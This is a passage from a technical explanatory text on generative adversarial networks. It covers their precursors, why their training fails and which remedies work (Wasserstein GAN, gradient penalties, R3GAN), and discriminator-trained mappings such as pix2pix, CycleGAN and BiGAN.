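as the probability that x is real. It then adjusts the parameters of p until these probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. The formula is that of a GAN's best discriminator, with the model in place of the real data and the noise in place of the generator. *f-GAN* (2016) accordingly describes the method as a special case of a GAN with a fixed generator, in which the discriminator learns the data distribution.

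The noise is fixed, so the model has no opponent that learns. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a researcher can reuse a trained model as the noise for the next one, which gives a series of improving models and what they call "an informal competition mechanism". Unlike a GAN, the method also needs formulas for the densities of the model and the noise.

Goodfellow (2014), in *On distinguishability criteria for estimating generative models*, examined how far the resemblance goes. He showed that a variant of noise-contrastive estimation with a changing generator is equivalent to maximum likelihood, the standard way of fitting a model. However, he found that when the generator is the part that learns, as in a GAN, recovering maximum likelihood requires abandoning the game of telling samples apart.

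Ben-David and colleagues also proposed using a classifier as a measure in 2006, in research on domain adaptation, as Ajakan, Germain and colleagues (2014) explain in *Domain-Adversarial Neural Networks*. They suggested estimating how far apart source and target data are by training a classifier to separate them. If its error rate on new examples is ε, the estimated distance is 2(1 − 2ε), which is 0 for a classifier that does no better than chance and 2 for a perfect one. Ben-David and colleagues also pointed out that it is useful to find a representation that makes the two sets as hard to tell apart as possible. The aim of domain-adversarial training was therefore published eight years before GANs, though without a neural network that learned the representation against the classifier.

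### Where the later methods came from

Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, presented a network that learns to ignore where its data came from. The first version appeared in September 2014, three months after the GAN preprint. It cites neither Ben-David's theory nor Schmidhuber. It describes the GAN preprint as the most closely related work, but as "concurrent" and with a quite different goal. An appendix shows how to obtain the same updates in the style of a GAN, with separate losses for the encoder and the adversary. Ganin and Lempitsky tried one such pair of losses and saw no significant improvement. Their main method reverses the sign of the adversary's gradient before it reaches the encoder. Schmidhuber had done something close to this in 1992, when he used one gradient with opposite signs.

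In a paper published in December 2014, Ajakan and colleagues derived their training objective from theory, using Ben-David's distance. They mentioned GANs only as another use of an adversarial objective. They also noted earlier minimax methods, from 2005 onwards, for making linear classifiers robust to changes in the input distribution, but those methods did not learn the representation.

The two groups then collaborated. In *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) describe the combined approach as "directly derived" from Ben-David's work. They call the GAN, previously described as the most related work, "an idea related to ours", but add that the GAN paper's remedy for weak gradients early in training would carry over directly to their method. By these accounts, domain-adversarial training developed in parallel with GANs rather than from them.

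In work on fairness, Edwards and Storkey trained encoders to hide attributes such as sex. They write that, to their knowledge, Schmidhuber's 1991 report introduced the adversarial approach. They name the domain-adversarial work of Ganin and colleagues as their inspiration, and they take their alternating gradient steps from the GAN paper.

Abadi and Andersen (2016) drew more directly on GANs in *Learning to Protect Communications with Adversarial Neural Cryptography*, where they trained networks to encrypt messages against an eavesdropping network. Cryptographers normally require a cipher to withstand every attacker within some limit on computing power. Abadi and Andersen say they build on GAN training, which involves only one adversary or a few that improve as training goes on. They also place their work after the research on fair representations, including that of Edwards and Storkey. However,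 their eavesdropper's task differs from that of a GAN's discriminator, because it tries to reconstruct the hidden message and does not have to tell an encrypted message from random numbers.

### What was new in 2014

Both the contest between networks and the use of a classifier to compare two sets of data predate GANs. Schmidhuber's article used the first idea but did not compare generated samples with real ones. Noise-contrastive estimation used the second but had no generator that learned. The GAN paper combined the two ideas to train a generator, and proved that the idealised game reaches its optimum when the generator's distribution matches that of the data.

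GANs also made the older pattern widely known. All the later papers above discuss GANs, including those that took their main idea from elsewhere. Edwards and Storkey cite the GAN paper for alternating updates, although Schmidhuber had already alternated updates between the two sides of his system in 1992.

Predictability minimisation is in one respect a closer ancestor than GANs of the methods for hiding information. In both predictability minimisation and these later methods, an encoder turns data into a representation, and an adversary uses that representation to predict a variable. Schmidhuber's predictors guessed another part of the representation, whereas the adversary in the later methods guesses a fixed label such as sex or origin. With a fixed label, the encoder can defeat the adversary by producing the same output for every input, so the later methods need a task loss, which Schmidhuber's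 could do without.

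## Why does GAN training break down, and which remedies work?

In theory, GAN training ends with a generator that reproduces the data, but in practice it often fails. The generator may receive almost no gradient to learn from, the two networks may oscillate without converging, or the generator may produce only a few of the kinds of sample found in the data. Even if training reaches an equilibrium, the result can be poor, because a discriminator of limited size misses some differences between real and generated data.

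### Vanishing gradients

A discriminator computes a raw score c, which can be any number, and converts it into a probability, D = 1/(1 + e^−c). A score of 0 gives ½, and a score of −4.6 gives 0.01. For each generated sample, the generator's gradient is the product of three slopes: the loss with respect to the score, the score with respect to the sample, and the sample with respect to the generator's parameters. If any of these is close to zero, the generator hardly changes.

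The original generator loss, log(1 − D), has a slope of size D with respect to the discriminator's score before the sigmoid. Early in training, the discriminator might give a generated image a 0.01 probability of being real, which makes the slope only 0.01. The generator therefore learns most slowly when its output is worst. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested maximising log D instead, which is now called the non-saturating loss. Its slope has size 1 − D, according to the gradient formulas in *The relativistic discriminator* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2018). At D = 0.01, that slope is 0.99, or 99 times as large.

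This does not prevent the slope of the score with respect to the sample from vanishing, which can also happen. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, traced the problem to the shape of the data. A generator that receives 100 random numbers can vary its output in at most 100 independent directions, even if each image has 784 pixels. Its samples therefore lie on thin surfaces that fill almost none of the space of all possible images. There is strong evidence that natural images are similarly confined.

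If real and generated samples each lie on a low-dimensional surface, the two surfaces usually overlap very little, just as two wires in a room usually touch at a few points at most. Arjovsky and Bottou proved that unless the surfaces line up exactly, which a tiny random shift of either would prevent, their overlap has zero probability under either distribution. A perfect discriminator then exists. It outputs 1 on real samples and 0 on generated ones, and it is flat around almost every sample, so it gives the generator no direction in which to improve.

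The generator's gradient shrinks as a real, imperfect discriminator gets closer to the perfect one. Let ε be the largest gap between the two, counting both output and slope. Under the original loss, the generator's gradient is smaller than Mε/(1 − ε), where M limits how strongly the generator's output responds to its parameters. With M = 1, this upper bound is 0.11 at ε = 0.1 and 0.001 at ε = 0.001.

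To test this, Arjovsky and Bottou trained a convolutional GAN for 1, 10 and 25 passes through the data. Each time, they froze the generator and trained a new discriminator from scratch, much as an attacker tests a frozen encoder. The new discriminator reached perfect accuracy, sometimes in fewer than 50 steps. It did so even against the generator trained for 25 passes, whose samples looked very good. Under the original loss, the generator's gradient shrank by about five orders of magnitude over 4,000 discriminator steps, even in the best case.

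The non-saturating loss fails differently because its gradient divides the discriminator's slope by its output. Near a perfect discriminator, both are close to zero, so small errors in either dominate the result. Arjovsky and Bottou modelled these errors as independent random noise and found that the generator's updates then have infinite variance. They acknowledge that the independence assumption is too strong, but in their experiment the gradients grew and became noisier as the discriminator improved, except when the GAN had already converged. The updates also made the samples markedly worse.

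This conflicts with the 2014 convergence proof, which requires the discriminator to reach its optimum before every generator update. In practice, a GAN with either loss needs a discriminator good enough to be informative but not so good that its gradient becomes useless.

### The Wasserstein GAN

The Jensen-Shannon divergence can have zero gradient even when the generator's output is wrong. Suppose every real sample is the number 0 and the generator always outputs t. If t is not 0, the best discriminator separates the two perfectly, and the divergence is log 2, about 0.693, whether t is 100 or 0.001. It drops to 0 only at t = 0. Because the divergence is constant for all other values of t, gradient descent would never move t toward 0.

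The Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance, is the least work needed to rearrange one distribution into another, where the work of moving some probability is the amount moved times the distance. In the example, all the probability has to move from t to 0, so the Wasserstein distance is |t|, and its slope has size 1 however far away the generator is. *Recognition and Synthesis of Object Transport Motion* (2020) draws the same contrast with the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The Wasserstein distance also reflects missing kinds of sample. If half the data are at 0 and half at 1, and the generator outputs only 0, then half the probability has to move by 1, so the distance is ½.

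Searching through every possible rearrangement is intractable for images, but the same distance has another formula:

W = max over f of { E_real[f(x)] − E_generated[f(x)] },

where f may be any function whose slope never exceeds 1. In the example with t above 0, the function f(x) = −x gives 0 − (−t) = t, which is the right answer. The limit on the slope is essential, because f(x) = −1000x would give 1000t, and without a limit there would be no maximum.

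*Wasserstein GAN* (2017), which Arjovsky and Bottou wrote with Soumith Chintala, uses a network in place of f. They call it the critic because it gives each sample a score rather than a probability. The critic takes five training steps for each generator step, using batches of 64 samples. After every critic step, the program clips the critic's parameters to between −0.01 and 0.01, which limits the critic's slope. The generator then takes a step that raises the critic's average score for generated samples. A critic close to its optimum still gives a useful gradient, so it no longer needs to be kept weak.

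Clipping the critic's parameters keeps its slope below some constant, but that constant depends on the network's design (*Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, 2017). *Wasserstein GAN* itself calls clipping "a clearly terrible way" to limit the slope. A wide clipping range can slow the critic's training because the parameters may take a long time to reach its edges, while a narrow range can make gradients vanish in a network with many layers. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* replaced clipping with a penalty that grows as the critic's slope departs from 1, a version known as WGAN-GP.

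The practical gains are less clear than the theory suggests. Jolicoeur-Martineau cites a large 2017 comparison in which GANs with alternative losses did not consistently beat the original GAN, and adds that WGAN-GP needs much more computation.

Arjovsky and Bottou also proposed keeping the original game but adding random noise to both the real and the generated samples. The noise spreads each distribution through the whole space, so the two overlap. If the real samples are at 0, the generated ones are at 0.5, and both receive Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is about 0.03 instead of 0.693. It then falls smoothly to 0 as the generator approaches the data. However, the generator learns to match a blurred version of the data, so the noise has to shrink as training goes on.

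### Cycling around the saddle point

Even with useful gradients, training may not settle. Recall the game V = xy, where one player lowers V through x, the other raises it through y, and the saddle point is at zero. If both take gradient steps of size 0.1 at the same time, the new positions are

x′ = x − 0.1y and y′ = y + 0.1x.

Squaring and adding these, the terms in xy cancel, leaving

x′² + y′² = 1.01 × (x² + y²).

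Each round therefore multiplies the distance from the saddle point by √1.01, or about 1.005, and 100 rounds multiply it by 1.64. The players spiral outwards, although each always moves in the direction that improves its own result. Smaller steps only slow this down. With steps of 0.01, the players need 1,000 rounds to travel about as far around the saddle point, and their distance from it still grows by 5 per cent. If the players take turns instead, they circle the saddle point without getting closer.

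*Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) shows that training can cycle around the solution even in a very small GAN. Every real sample is 0. The generator has one parameter, θ, and always outputs it. The discriminator also has one parameter, ψ, and gives a sample x the raw score ψx. Suppose the generator starts at θ = 1. The discriminator makes ψ negative so that numbers above 0 look fake, and this pushes θ down towards 0. But ψ keeps falling as long as θ is above 0, so it is most negative when θ reaches 0, and θ overshoots. Once θ is below 0, ψ rises until it becomes positive and pushes θ back up, and θ overshoots 0 again.

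Near the saddle point, this GAN behaves like the game xy with steps half as large. Mescheder and colleagues proved that each simultaneous step moves the parameters θ and ψ further from the saddle point, whatever the learning rate. With infinitely small steps, θ² + ψ² stays constant, so the parameters move in a circle. In their experiments, alternating steps also produced stable cycles.

Training can cycle because nothing flattens the discriminator once the generator is right. At θ = 0, the score is ψ × 0 = 0 for every value of ψ, so moving ψ to 0 doesn't improve the discriminator's loss, yet any other value pushes the generator away. The same can happen with images if they lie on a low-dimensional surface. When the generator matches the data, a slope that points off the surface doesn't affect the discriminator's loss, but it does move the generator. Nagarajan and Kolter had earlier proved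 that GAN training converges near the saddle point when both distributions spread through the whole space. Data confined to a low-dimensional surface can therefore cause both vanishing gradients and cycling.

An encoder and an adversary with opposed objectives could circle in the same way, because this mechanism doesn't depend on the generator making images or the discriminator telling real from fake.

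### Gradient penalties

A simple remedy is to penalize the discriminator's slope. In the game xy, this means subtracting (γ/2)y² from the quantity the second player tries to increase, where γ is the strength of the penalty. That player's step becomes y′ = y + 0.1(x − γy), where the −γy term pulls y towards 0. The table shows the distance from the saddle point after 100 simultaneous rounds, starting from x = 1 and y = 0.

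| Penalty γ | Distance after 100 rounds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.0004 |
| 10 | 0.37 |

At γ = 0.5, the players spiral inwards to the saddle point. At γ = 2, they approach it directly. At γ = 10, the penalty holds y so close to 0 that x receives very little gradient, and progress is slow again.

For real networks, Mescheder and colleagues proposed two versions of this penalty:

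R1 = (γ/2) × the average of ‖∇D(x)‖² over real samples,

R2 = (γ/2) × the average of ‖∇D(x)‖² over generated samples.

Here D is the discriminator's raw score, and ‖∇D(x)‖ is its steepest slope at x. In the one-parameter GAN, both penalties reduce to (γ/2)ψ². Mescheder and colleagues proved that with either penalty and a small enough learning rate, training converges from any starting point sufficiently near the equilibrium, even when the data lie on lower-dimensional surfaces. The proof assumes that some setting of the generator reproduces the data exactly and that the discriminator can detect any departure from that setting. It doesn't show that training gets near the equilibrium.

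Some of the remedies for vanishing gradients fail on the one-parameter GAN. In a Wasserstein GAN, the best critic has a slope of −1 when the generator's parameter θ is above 0 and +1 when it is below. The critic can't switch between these slopes in a fixed number of gradient steps each time θ crosses 0. WGAN-GP also fails, because its penalty is lowest at a slope of ±1 and so keeps the critic's slope away from 0 even when the generator is right. Adding noise to the samples makes training converge. The non-saturating loss also converges when the steps are infinitely small, but extremely slowly.

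A method that fails on this small example may still work on large networks. Mescheder and colleagues acknowledge that WGAN-GP, which fails on it, has worked well in practice. When they compared five training methods on four two-dimensional data sets with six network designs, R1 and R2 did only slightly better than WGAN-GP or no penalty. The difference was clearer with images. On all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and on faces of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, training without a penalty soon led to mode collapse, while training with R1 stayed stable.

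### Mode collapse

In mode collapse, the generator turns many different noise inputs into the same output or a few similar ones. Goodfellow and colleagues called this "the Helvetica scenario" in 2014 and warned against training the generator too much without updating the discriminator.

This is dangerous because of the order of min and max. Suppose the data contain ten equally common kinds of sample and the generator makes only kind 1. In the intended game, the discriminator responds to the generator. Its best response gives kind 1 a probability of being real of 0.1/(0.1 + 1), or 0.09, and every other kind a probability of 1. The generator is trained to minimize the value of the game, but collapse leaves that value at −0.335, far above the minimum of −1.386.

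If the discriminator instead goes first and the generator responds, the generator can put all its output wherever the discriminator's probability is highest. The discriminator therefore does best by outputting ½ for everything. A generator that makes only kind 1 then scores −1.386, the same as a perfect generator. Barnett proved more generally that, in an idealised GAN, the best generator against a fixed, continuous discriminator maps every noise input to a sample that the discriminator rates most likely to be real.

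Alternating gradient steps don't clearly follow either order. If the generator moves too far against a discriminator that rejects kind 1, it switches entirely to another kind. The discriminator then learns to reject that kind, and the generator switches again. Barnett reproduces an example from Metz and colleagues (2016) in which the data formed several clusters in a plane. Their GAN produced one cluster at a time, switching to another as the discriminator learned to reject each one.

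Arjovsky and Bottou offer a different explanation, based on the non-saturating loss. They proved that when the discriminator is at its optimum and both distributions have densities, the gradient of this loss equals that of

KL(p_g ‖ p_data) − 2 × JSD(p_g, p_data).

This quantity penalises missing kinds only lightly. If the generator covers five of the ten kinds evenly, the KL term is log 2, or 0.69, and subtracting twice the Jensen-Shannon divergence leaves 0.26. The reverse divergence, KL(p_data ‖ p_g), which maximum likelihood minimises, would be infinite. But a generator that covers all ten kinds evenly scores 0, which is lower, so the loss can't by itself explain the collapse. GANs built to minimise the maximum-likelihood divergence have also produced only a few kinds of sample, which suggests that the training procedure matters more than the divergence.

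To measure mode collapse, researchers need data with a known number of kinds. StackedMNIST combines three handwritten digits into one colour image, which gives 1,000 equally common combinations. A classifier trained on ordinary digits identifies the combination in each generated image, and researchers count how many different combinations the generator produces. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern Baseline GAN* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) lists 99 combinations for DCGAN, a convolutional GAN, 959 for WGAN-GP, and 940 for StyleGAN2, a widely used image generator.

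Counting kinds doesn't measure how evenly a generator produces them, so Huang and colleagues also report the KL divergence from the generator's mix of kinds to an even mix of all 1000. If StyleGAN2 had produced its 940 kinds equally often, the divergence would have been log(1000/940), or 0.06. It was 0.42, so StyleGAN2 produced some of those kinds much more often than others.

### What a discriminator of limited size can miss

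Even if training reaches the solution of the game, that solution may be poor, because a discriminator with a limited number of parameters can't detect every difference between two distributions. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (2017) examines this using a "neural net distance", which is small if none of the discriminators that a given network can represent tells the two distributions apart well.

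A generator can make this distance small with surprisingly few distinct outputs. Suppose it memorises m random samples from the true distribution. For any one discriminator with outputs between 0 and 1, the average over those samples will probably be close to the true average, and the chance of an error above ε is at most 2e^(−2mε²). The number of meaningfully different discriminators grows exponentially with the number of parameters p. Once m is large compared with p/ε², the error is probably below ε for all of them at once. On the order of p/ε² distinct outputs are therefore enough, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

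This limit may not matter much for large networks. The StyleGAN2 discriminator that Huang and colleagues tested has about 24 million parameters, so at ε = 0.1 the formula gives 2.4 billion distinct images, and a generator limited to that number could still be very diverse. The argument shows that success against the discriminator doesn't prove the generator has learned the whole distribution, but it doesn't explain why DCGAN covered only 99 kinds out of 1,000.

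A larger discriminator detects more but needs more data. With continuous data, an unlimited discriminator could separate the true distribution from any finite sample of it, including the training set, by memorising the sample. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* shows that the neural net distance avoids this problem, so a moderate number of training examples is enough to estimate it. *On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* (2017) finds that generalisation depends on keeping the set of discriminators small, whatever the size of the generator, though the set must still be rich enough to tell different distributions apart.

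Some games between limited networks have no saddle point. Suppose the data are half A and half B, but the generator can only produce always A or always B. If it produces A, the best discriminator gives A a probability of ⅓ and B a probability of 1, so the generator does better by switching to B. The best discriminator then swaps these probabilities, and the generator does better by switching back. No pair of settings is stable, so an algorithm that searches for a saddle point must fail. The minimax value is −0.955, while the value with min and max swapped is −1.386.

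The difficulty disappears if the generator can mix its options. Two generators, one producing A and the other B, match the data exactly when each is used half the time, and the best discriminator then outputs ½ for everything. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* proves more generally that a mixture of a reasonable number of generator networks performs nearly as well as an infinite mixture. The paper also uses this idea to design a single larger generator for which an approximate equilibrium exists. Gradient steps may still circle the equilibrium instead of reaching it.

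### R3GAN

Huang and colleagues combined two existing remedies, one for instability and one for mode collapse, in a model called R3GAN, released in January 2025. For stability, they use both gradient penalties, R1 and R2. For mode collapse, they use a loss from Jolicoeur-Martineau in which the discriminator judges samples in pairs. If a real sample has a raw score of C_real and a generated one has C_gen, then

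1 / (1 + e^−(C_real − C_gen))

is the discriminator's probability that the real sample is the more realistic of the two. Scores of 2 and 1 give 0.73. The discriminator's training raises the logarithm of this probability, and the generator's training raises the logarithm of the same expression with the two scores swapped. This is called a relativistic loss.

Jolicoeur-Martineau argues for the paired loss because half the samples in each training batch are fake, so the discriminator should become less sure about the real ones if the generated ones start to look more real. In an ordinary GAN, the generator's loss doesn't depend on the real samples' scores. Huang and colleagues stress a different benefit. An ordinary discriminator may separate real from generated samples with a single boundary, and the generator can then lower its loss by moving all its samples just across it, wherever that is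 easiest. The paired loss compares each generated sample with a real one, which in effect places a boundary near every real sample. Huang and colleagues rely on earlier work by Sun and colleagues, who showed that the ordinary loss has exponentially many bad local minima, while the paired loss has none that correspond to missing kinds of data.

Training may still fail to converge with a loss that has no such minima. In the one-parameter GAN, the real sample is 0 and always has a score of 0, so the difference between the scores is the generated sample's score, and the paired game is the same cycling game as before. Huang and colleagues proved that training with the relativistic loss does not always converge without a penalty, but that it does with R1 or R2, under assumptions similar to those of Mescheder and colleagues. Like the earlier proof, theirs covers only training that starts near the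 equilibrium and uses a small learning rate.

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) proves convergence to a saddle point for a minimax game used to choose which data to collect for a learned simulator, but the theorem does not apply to training a generator and a discriminator together.

An experiment on StackedMNIST shows how much the gap matters. Huang and colleagues trained the same small network with four losses.

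| Loss | Kinds covered, out of 1,000 | KL divergence from an even mix |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GAN with R1 | Training diverged | – |
| Relativistic with R1 | Training diverged | – |
| Ordinary GAN with R1 and R2 | 693 | 0.927 |
| Relativistic with R1 and R2 | 1,000 | 0.078 |

In theory, R1 alone is enough for convergence near the equilibrium, but here training broke down early, and for the relativistic loss no penalty strength between 0.1 and 100 prevented this. In each failed run, the discriminator's gradient on generated samples exploded. R1 limits the slope only at real samples, and early in training the generated samples are far from them. Adding R2 stabilised both losses, and the relativistic loss then covered the kinds that the ordinary one missed. In this experiment, the penalties and the pairing therefore solved separate problems. The StyleGAN models train successfully with R1 alone,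 but they use many techniques that this network lacked.

Huang and colleagues then rebuilt StyleGAN2 around their loss in stages and tracked the Fréchet inception distance (FID) on faces of 256 by 256 pixels. FID compares the averages and spread of the features that a network trained to classify photographs computes for real and generated images, and lower is better. At each stage, they trained until the discriminator had seen 5 million real images.

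| Stage | FID |
|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 7.52 |
| With its special features and training tricks removed | 12.46 |
| With the new loss | 11.65 |
| With a more modern network design | 9.95 |
| With further changes to the network's building blocks | 7.05 |

The new loss accounts for 0.81 of the improvement after the tricks were removed, and the network design for the other 4.60. Huang and colleagues argue that the stable loss made the new design possible. The failed runs on StackedMNIST give this claim some support, but the sequence can't confirm it because it never combines the new design with StyleGAN2's loss.

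With longer training and tuned settings, R3GAN reached an FID of 2.75 on the same faces, against 3.78 for StyleGAN2. A latent diffusion model, which makes an image by removing noise step by step, scored 4.98 and needed 200 passes through its network for each image, while R3GAN needs one. On 64×64-pixel ImageNet images, R3GAN scored 2.09, slightly better than the 2.23 of EDM, a strong diffusion model. StyleGAN-XL scored even lower, at 1.52, but its discriminator uses a classifier already trained on ImageNet. FID also relies on such a classifier, so using one in the discriminator can improve the score without making the images look better to people.

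FID combines image quality and diversity in one score, so Huang and colleagues also report recall, the share of real images that fall within the range of the generated ones. R3GAN's recall on the faces was 0.49, higher than the 0.43 of the earlier StyleGAN2. On the small ImageNet pictures it was 0.59, slightly below the figure of about 0.63 that many diffusion models reach. Huang and colleagues had not yet tested R3GAN on higher-resolution ImageNet pictures or on large-scale text-to-image generation.

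## What mappings between kinds of data have discriminators been used to train?

The 2014 GAN turned random numbers into images, but the same kind of training works with other inputs. A generator given a street map instead of noise can be trained in much the same way to produce an aerial photograph. Researchers have since used discriminators to train mappings from one kind of image to another, from images to codes, and, in the last stage of training a diffusion model, from noise to finished images.

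### Paired images: pix2pix

*Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks* (Isola, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) introduced pix2pix, a general tool of this kind. It learns from pairs of images, such as a map and an aerial photograph of the same place. The obvious training method, penalising the pixel-by-pixel difference between the network's output and the true photograph, produces blur. If a pixel is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1) and the map doesn't show which, the best output under squared error is 0.5, a grey that appears in neither possible photograph. A discriminator can learn that such greys are a sign of a fake.

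A discriminator that receives only the output can't tell whether it fits the input. In pix2pix the discriminator therefore receives both, so a realistic photograph of the wrong place can also count as a fake. With x for the input and y for the true image, the objective is

min over G, max over D, of E[log D(x, y)] + E[log(1 − D(x, G(x)))] + λ × E[‖y − G(x)‖₁]

The last term measures absolute pixel differences, and λ is 100. Isola and colleagues first gave the generator noise as well as the image, but it learned to ignore the noise. In the final version, only dropout adds randomness, and the output for a given input hardly varies. Pix2pix therefore doesn't reproduce the full range of photographs that would fit a map.

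Isola and colleagues compared losses by generating street scenes from label maps, in which each colour marks a kind of object, such as road or car. A separate network then labelled the generated photographs, and they scored the results by the share of pixels where its labels matched the original map.

| Training loss | Share of pixels matching |
|---|---|
| Pixel differences only | 0.42 |
| Discriminator that receives the output only | 0.22 |
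| Discriminator that receives input and output | 0.57 |
| Pixel differences and output-only discriminator | 0.64 |
| Pixel differences and input-output discriminator | 0.66 |
| Real photographs | 0.80 |

When the discriminator received only the output and there was no other loss, the generator produced nearly the same street scene for every input. Adding the pixel loss prevented this, and with that loss in place, giving the discriminator the input as well made little difference.

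The pixel loss also constrains the overall layout, so the discriminator is needed mainly for texture. It scores overlapping 70-by-70-pixel patches and averages the results. Using a discriminator that covered the whole image gave a much worse score, 0.42 instead of 0.66.

### Unpaired images: CycleGAN

Paired examples are often unavailable. For instance, nobody has a photograph of the scene that Monet saw from his easel. *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park and colleagues, 2017) introduced CycleGAN, which needs only two separate collections of images, X and Y. One generator, G, turns images from X into images like those in Y, and another, F, does the reverse. One discriminator, D_Y, is trained to distinguish G's output from real images in Y, and another, D_X, is trained to distinguish F's output from real images in X.

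The discriminators alone don't determine which output belongs to which input. Suppose X contains photographs of a beach and a forest, and Y contains paintings of a beach and a forest. A generator that turns the beach photograph into the forest painting, and the forest photograph into the beach painting, produces exactly the paintings in Y, so even a perfect discriminator couldn't detect the mismatch.

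CycleGAN therefore adds a cycle-consistency loss, which penalises any difference between an image and the result of translating it there and back:

L_cyc = E_x[‖F(G(x)) − x‖₁] + E_y[‖G(F(y)) − y‖₁]

The full objective is

min over G and F, max over D_X and D_Y, of V(G, D_Y) + V(F, D_X) + 10 × L_cyc

Here each V is the value function of the 2014 GAN, with translated images in place of images made from noise. In practice, Zhu and colleagues replaced its logarithms with squared errors, which made training more stable. They also trained the discriminators on a store of 50 earlier outputs to reduce oscillation.

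The cycle loss rules out a generator that gives the same output for every input, because F could not recover the original from it. It doesn't rule out swapping beach and forest, since F can swap them back. Zhu and colleagues saw errors of this kind. CycleGAN sometimes exchanged the labels for trees and buildings, and it often turned paintings of daytime scenes into photographs of sunsets. It also had little success with changes of shape, such as turning dogs into cats.

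Zhu and colleagues showed people a real image beside a generated one and asked which was real. CycleGAN's aerial photographs fooled people in 26.8 per cent of trials and its maps in 23.2 per cent. The rate would be 50 per cent if people couldn't tell the difference. None of the four other unpaired methods exceeded 2.6 per cent.

Pix2pix, which trains on paired images, produced more accurate label maps from street photographs than CycleGAN, which trains on unpaired images. Pix2pix labelled 85 per cent of pixels correctly and CycleGAN 58 per cent. When CycleGAN was trained with its discriminators but no cycle loss, it produced the same label map for every photograph. It still labelled 53 per cent of pixels correctly because street scenes have such similar layouts.

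### The photograph hidden in the map

Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained CycleGAN to translate between aerial photographs and street maps, using about 1,000 of each. They found that it could translate a photograph into a map and back without losing much detail, even though a street map leaves out most of what a photograph contains. In one photograph that was not in the training data, a white roof had a pattern of black dots. The map showed the roof as solid grey, but the photograph reconstructed from that map had the dots in the right places.

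The first network had encoded the details in the map as a faint pattern of differences between neighbouring pixels. When Chu and colleagues amplified the local contrast, the pattern appeared even in areas that had looked empty. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 3/256 of the brightness range, too little for a person to notice, disrupted the reconstruction almost as much as stronger noise did. Saving the map as a JPEG, a format that discards fine detail, destroyed the reconstruction. Noise that varied smoothly across the map had little effect, which suggests that most of the information was in the fine pattern rather than the visible map.

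CycleGAN's losses reward the first network for hiding details of a photograph in the map it generates. Many photographs share the same correct map, because maps don't record the colour of a roof or the position of each tree. If the map contained only what a map should, the second network would have to guess these details to reconstruct the photograph, and the cycle loss would penalise every wrong guess. The discriminator penalises only differences it can detect, so a faint pattern that encodes the details keeps both losses low.

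Even tiny changes leave plenty of room for such a pattern. A colour map of 256 by 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers, each with 256 possible levels. If the network can set each number to either of two neighbouring levels, it can store 196,608 bits, or about 25 kilobytes, roughly the size of a compressed photograph with the same dimensions.

The second network also learns to decode the pattern. Chu and colleagues could make it produce almost any chosen photograph from almost any map by adding a faint signal to the map. As training went on, a weaker signal was enough, so the network was becoming more sensitive to it.

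A perfect discriminator would have prevented the hiding, because real maps don't contain the extra pattern. The discriminator in the experiment missed the pattern or penalised it too little. It was trained only to detect fake maps, so maps that fooled it could still contain the details of the photographs. An adversary trained to reconstruct the photograph from the map would have tested directly whether those details remained, but its objective would have conflicted with the cycle loss.

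### Discriminators for codes

Zhu and colleagues point out that CycleGAN resembles a pair of autoencoders. An autoencoder is an encoder and a decoder trained together so that the decoder can rebuild the input from the encoder's representation of it, called the code. The code in CycleGAN is an image, whereas in an ordinary autoencoder it is a short list of numbers. A list picked at random often decodes to something meaningless, as Shirvani (2026) explains in *Image Generation Models*, so an ordinary autoencoder is poor at generating new images.

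Makhzani, Goodfellow and colleagues (2015), in *Adversarial Autoencoders*, used a discriminator to solve this problem. The designer first chooses a distribution for the codes, such as a bell-shaped one. Training on each batch of images then has two phases:

1. The encoder and decoder take a step that reduces the reconstruction error.
2. The discriminator takes a step towards telling the encoder's codes from random samples of the chosen distribution, and the encoder takes a step that makes them harder to tell apart.

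If the codes end up following the chosen distribution, anyone can draw a new code from it and decode it into a new image.

A variational autoencoder has the same aim but uses a penalty based on the KL divergence. That penalty requires a formula for the chosen distribution, while a discriminator needs only samples from it. Makhzani and colleagues could therefore arrange codes for handwritten digits along a rolled-up sheet, a shape they had no explicit formula for. In a test with two-number codes and a bell-shaped distribution, the variational autoencoder left gaps in the space of codes, while the adversarial autoencoder filled it.

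They also reported a Parzen-window score of 340 on MNIST digits. Theis and colleagues found a much lower score for real training digits, so a score of 340 isn't evidence of more realistic images.

Matching the distribution doesn't hide information about individual images, because the discriminator compares the codes as a collection, and each code must still describe its own image well enough for the decoder to rebuild it.

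Donahue, Darrell and Krähenbühl (2016), in *Adversarial Feature Learning*, started from a GAN instead of an autoencoder. A GAN's generator turns codes into images, but nothing in the GAN turns images into codes. Their model, BiGAN, adds an encoder and gives the discriminator an image and a code together. Writing Enc for the encoder, the objective is

min over G and Enc, max over D, of E_x[log D(x, Enc(x))] + E_z[log(1 − D(G(z), z))]

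The discriminator must distinguish a real image paired with its computed code from a generated image paired with the random code that produced it. Dumoulin and colleagues independently proposed the same model and called it adversarially learned inference.

The encoder never receives a generated image, but it still has to learn to reverse the generator. Suppose there are only two codes and two images, and the generator turns code 0 into image A and code 1 into image B. If the encoder turns A into 1 and B into 0, a discriminator that examines images and codes separately cannot distinguish the encoder's data from the generator's. A discriminator that receives whole pairs always can, because the encoder's pairs are (A, 1) and (B, 0), and the generator's are (A, 0) and (B, 1). The two sets of pairs are identical only if the encoder turns A into 0 and B into 1.

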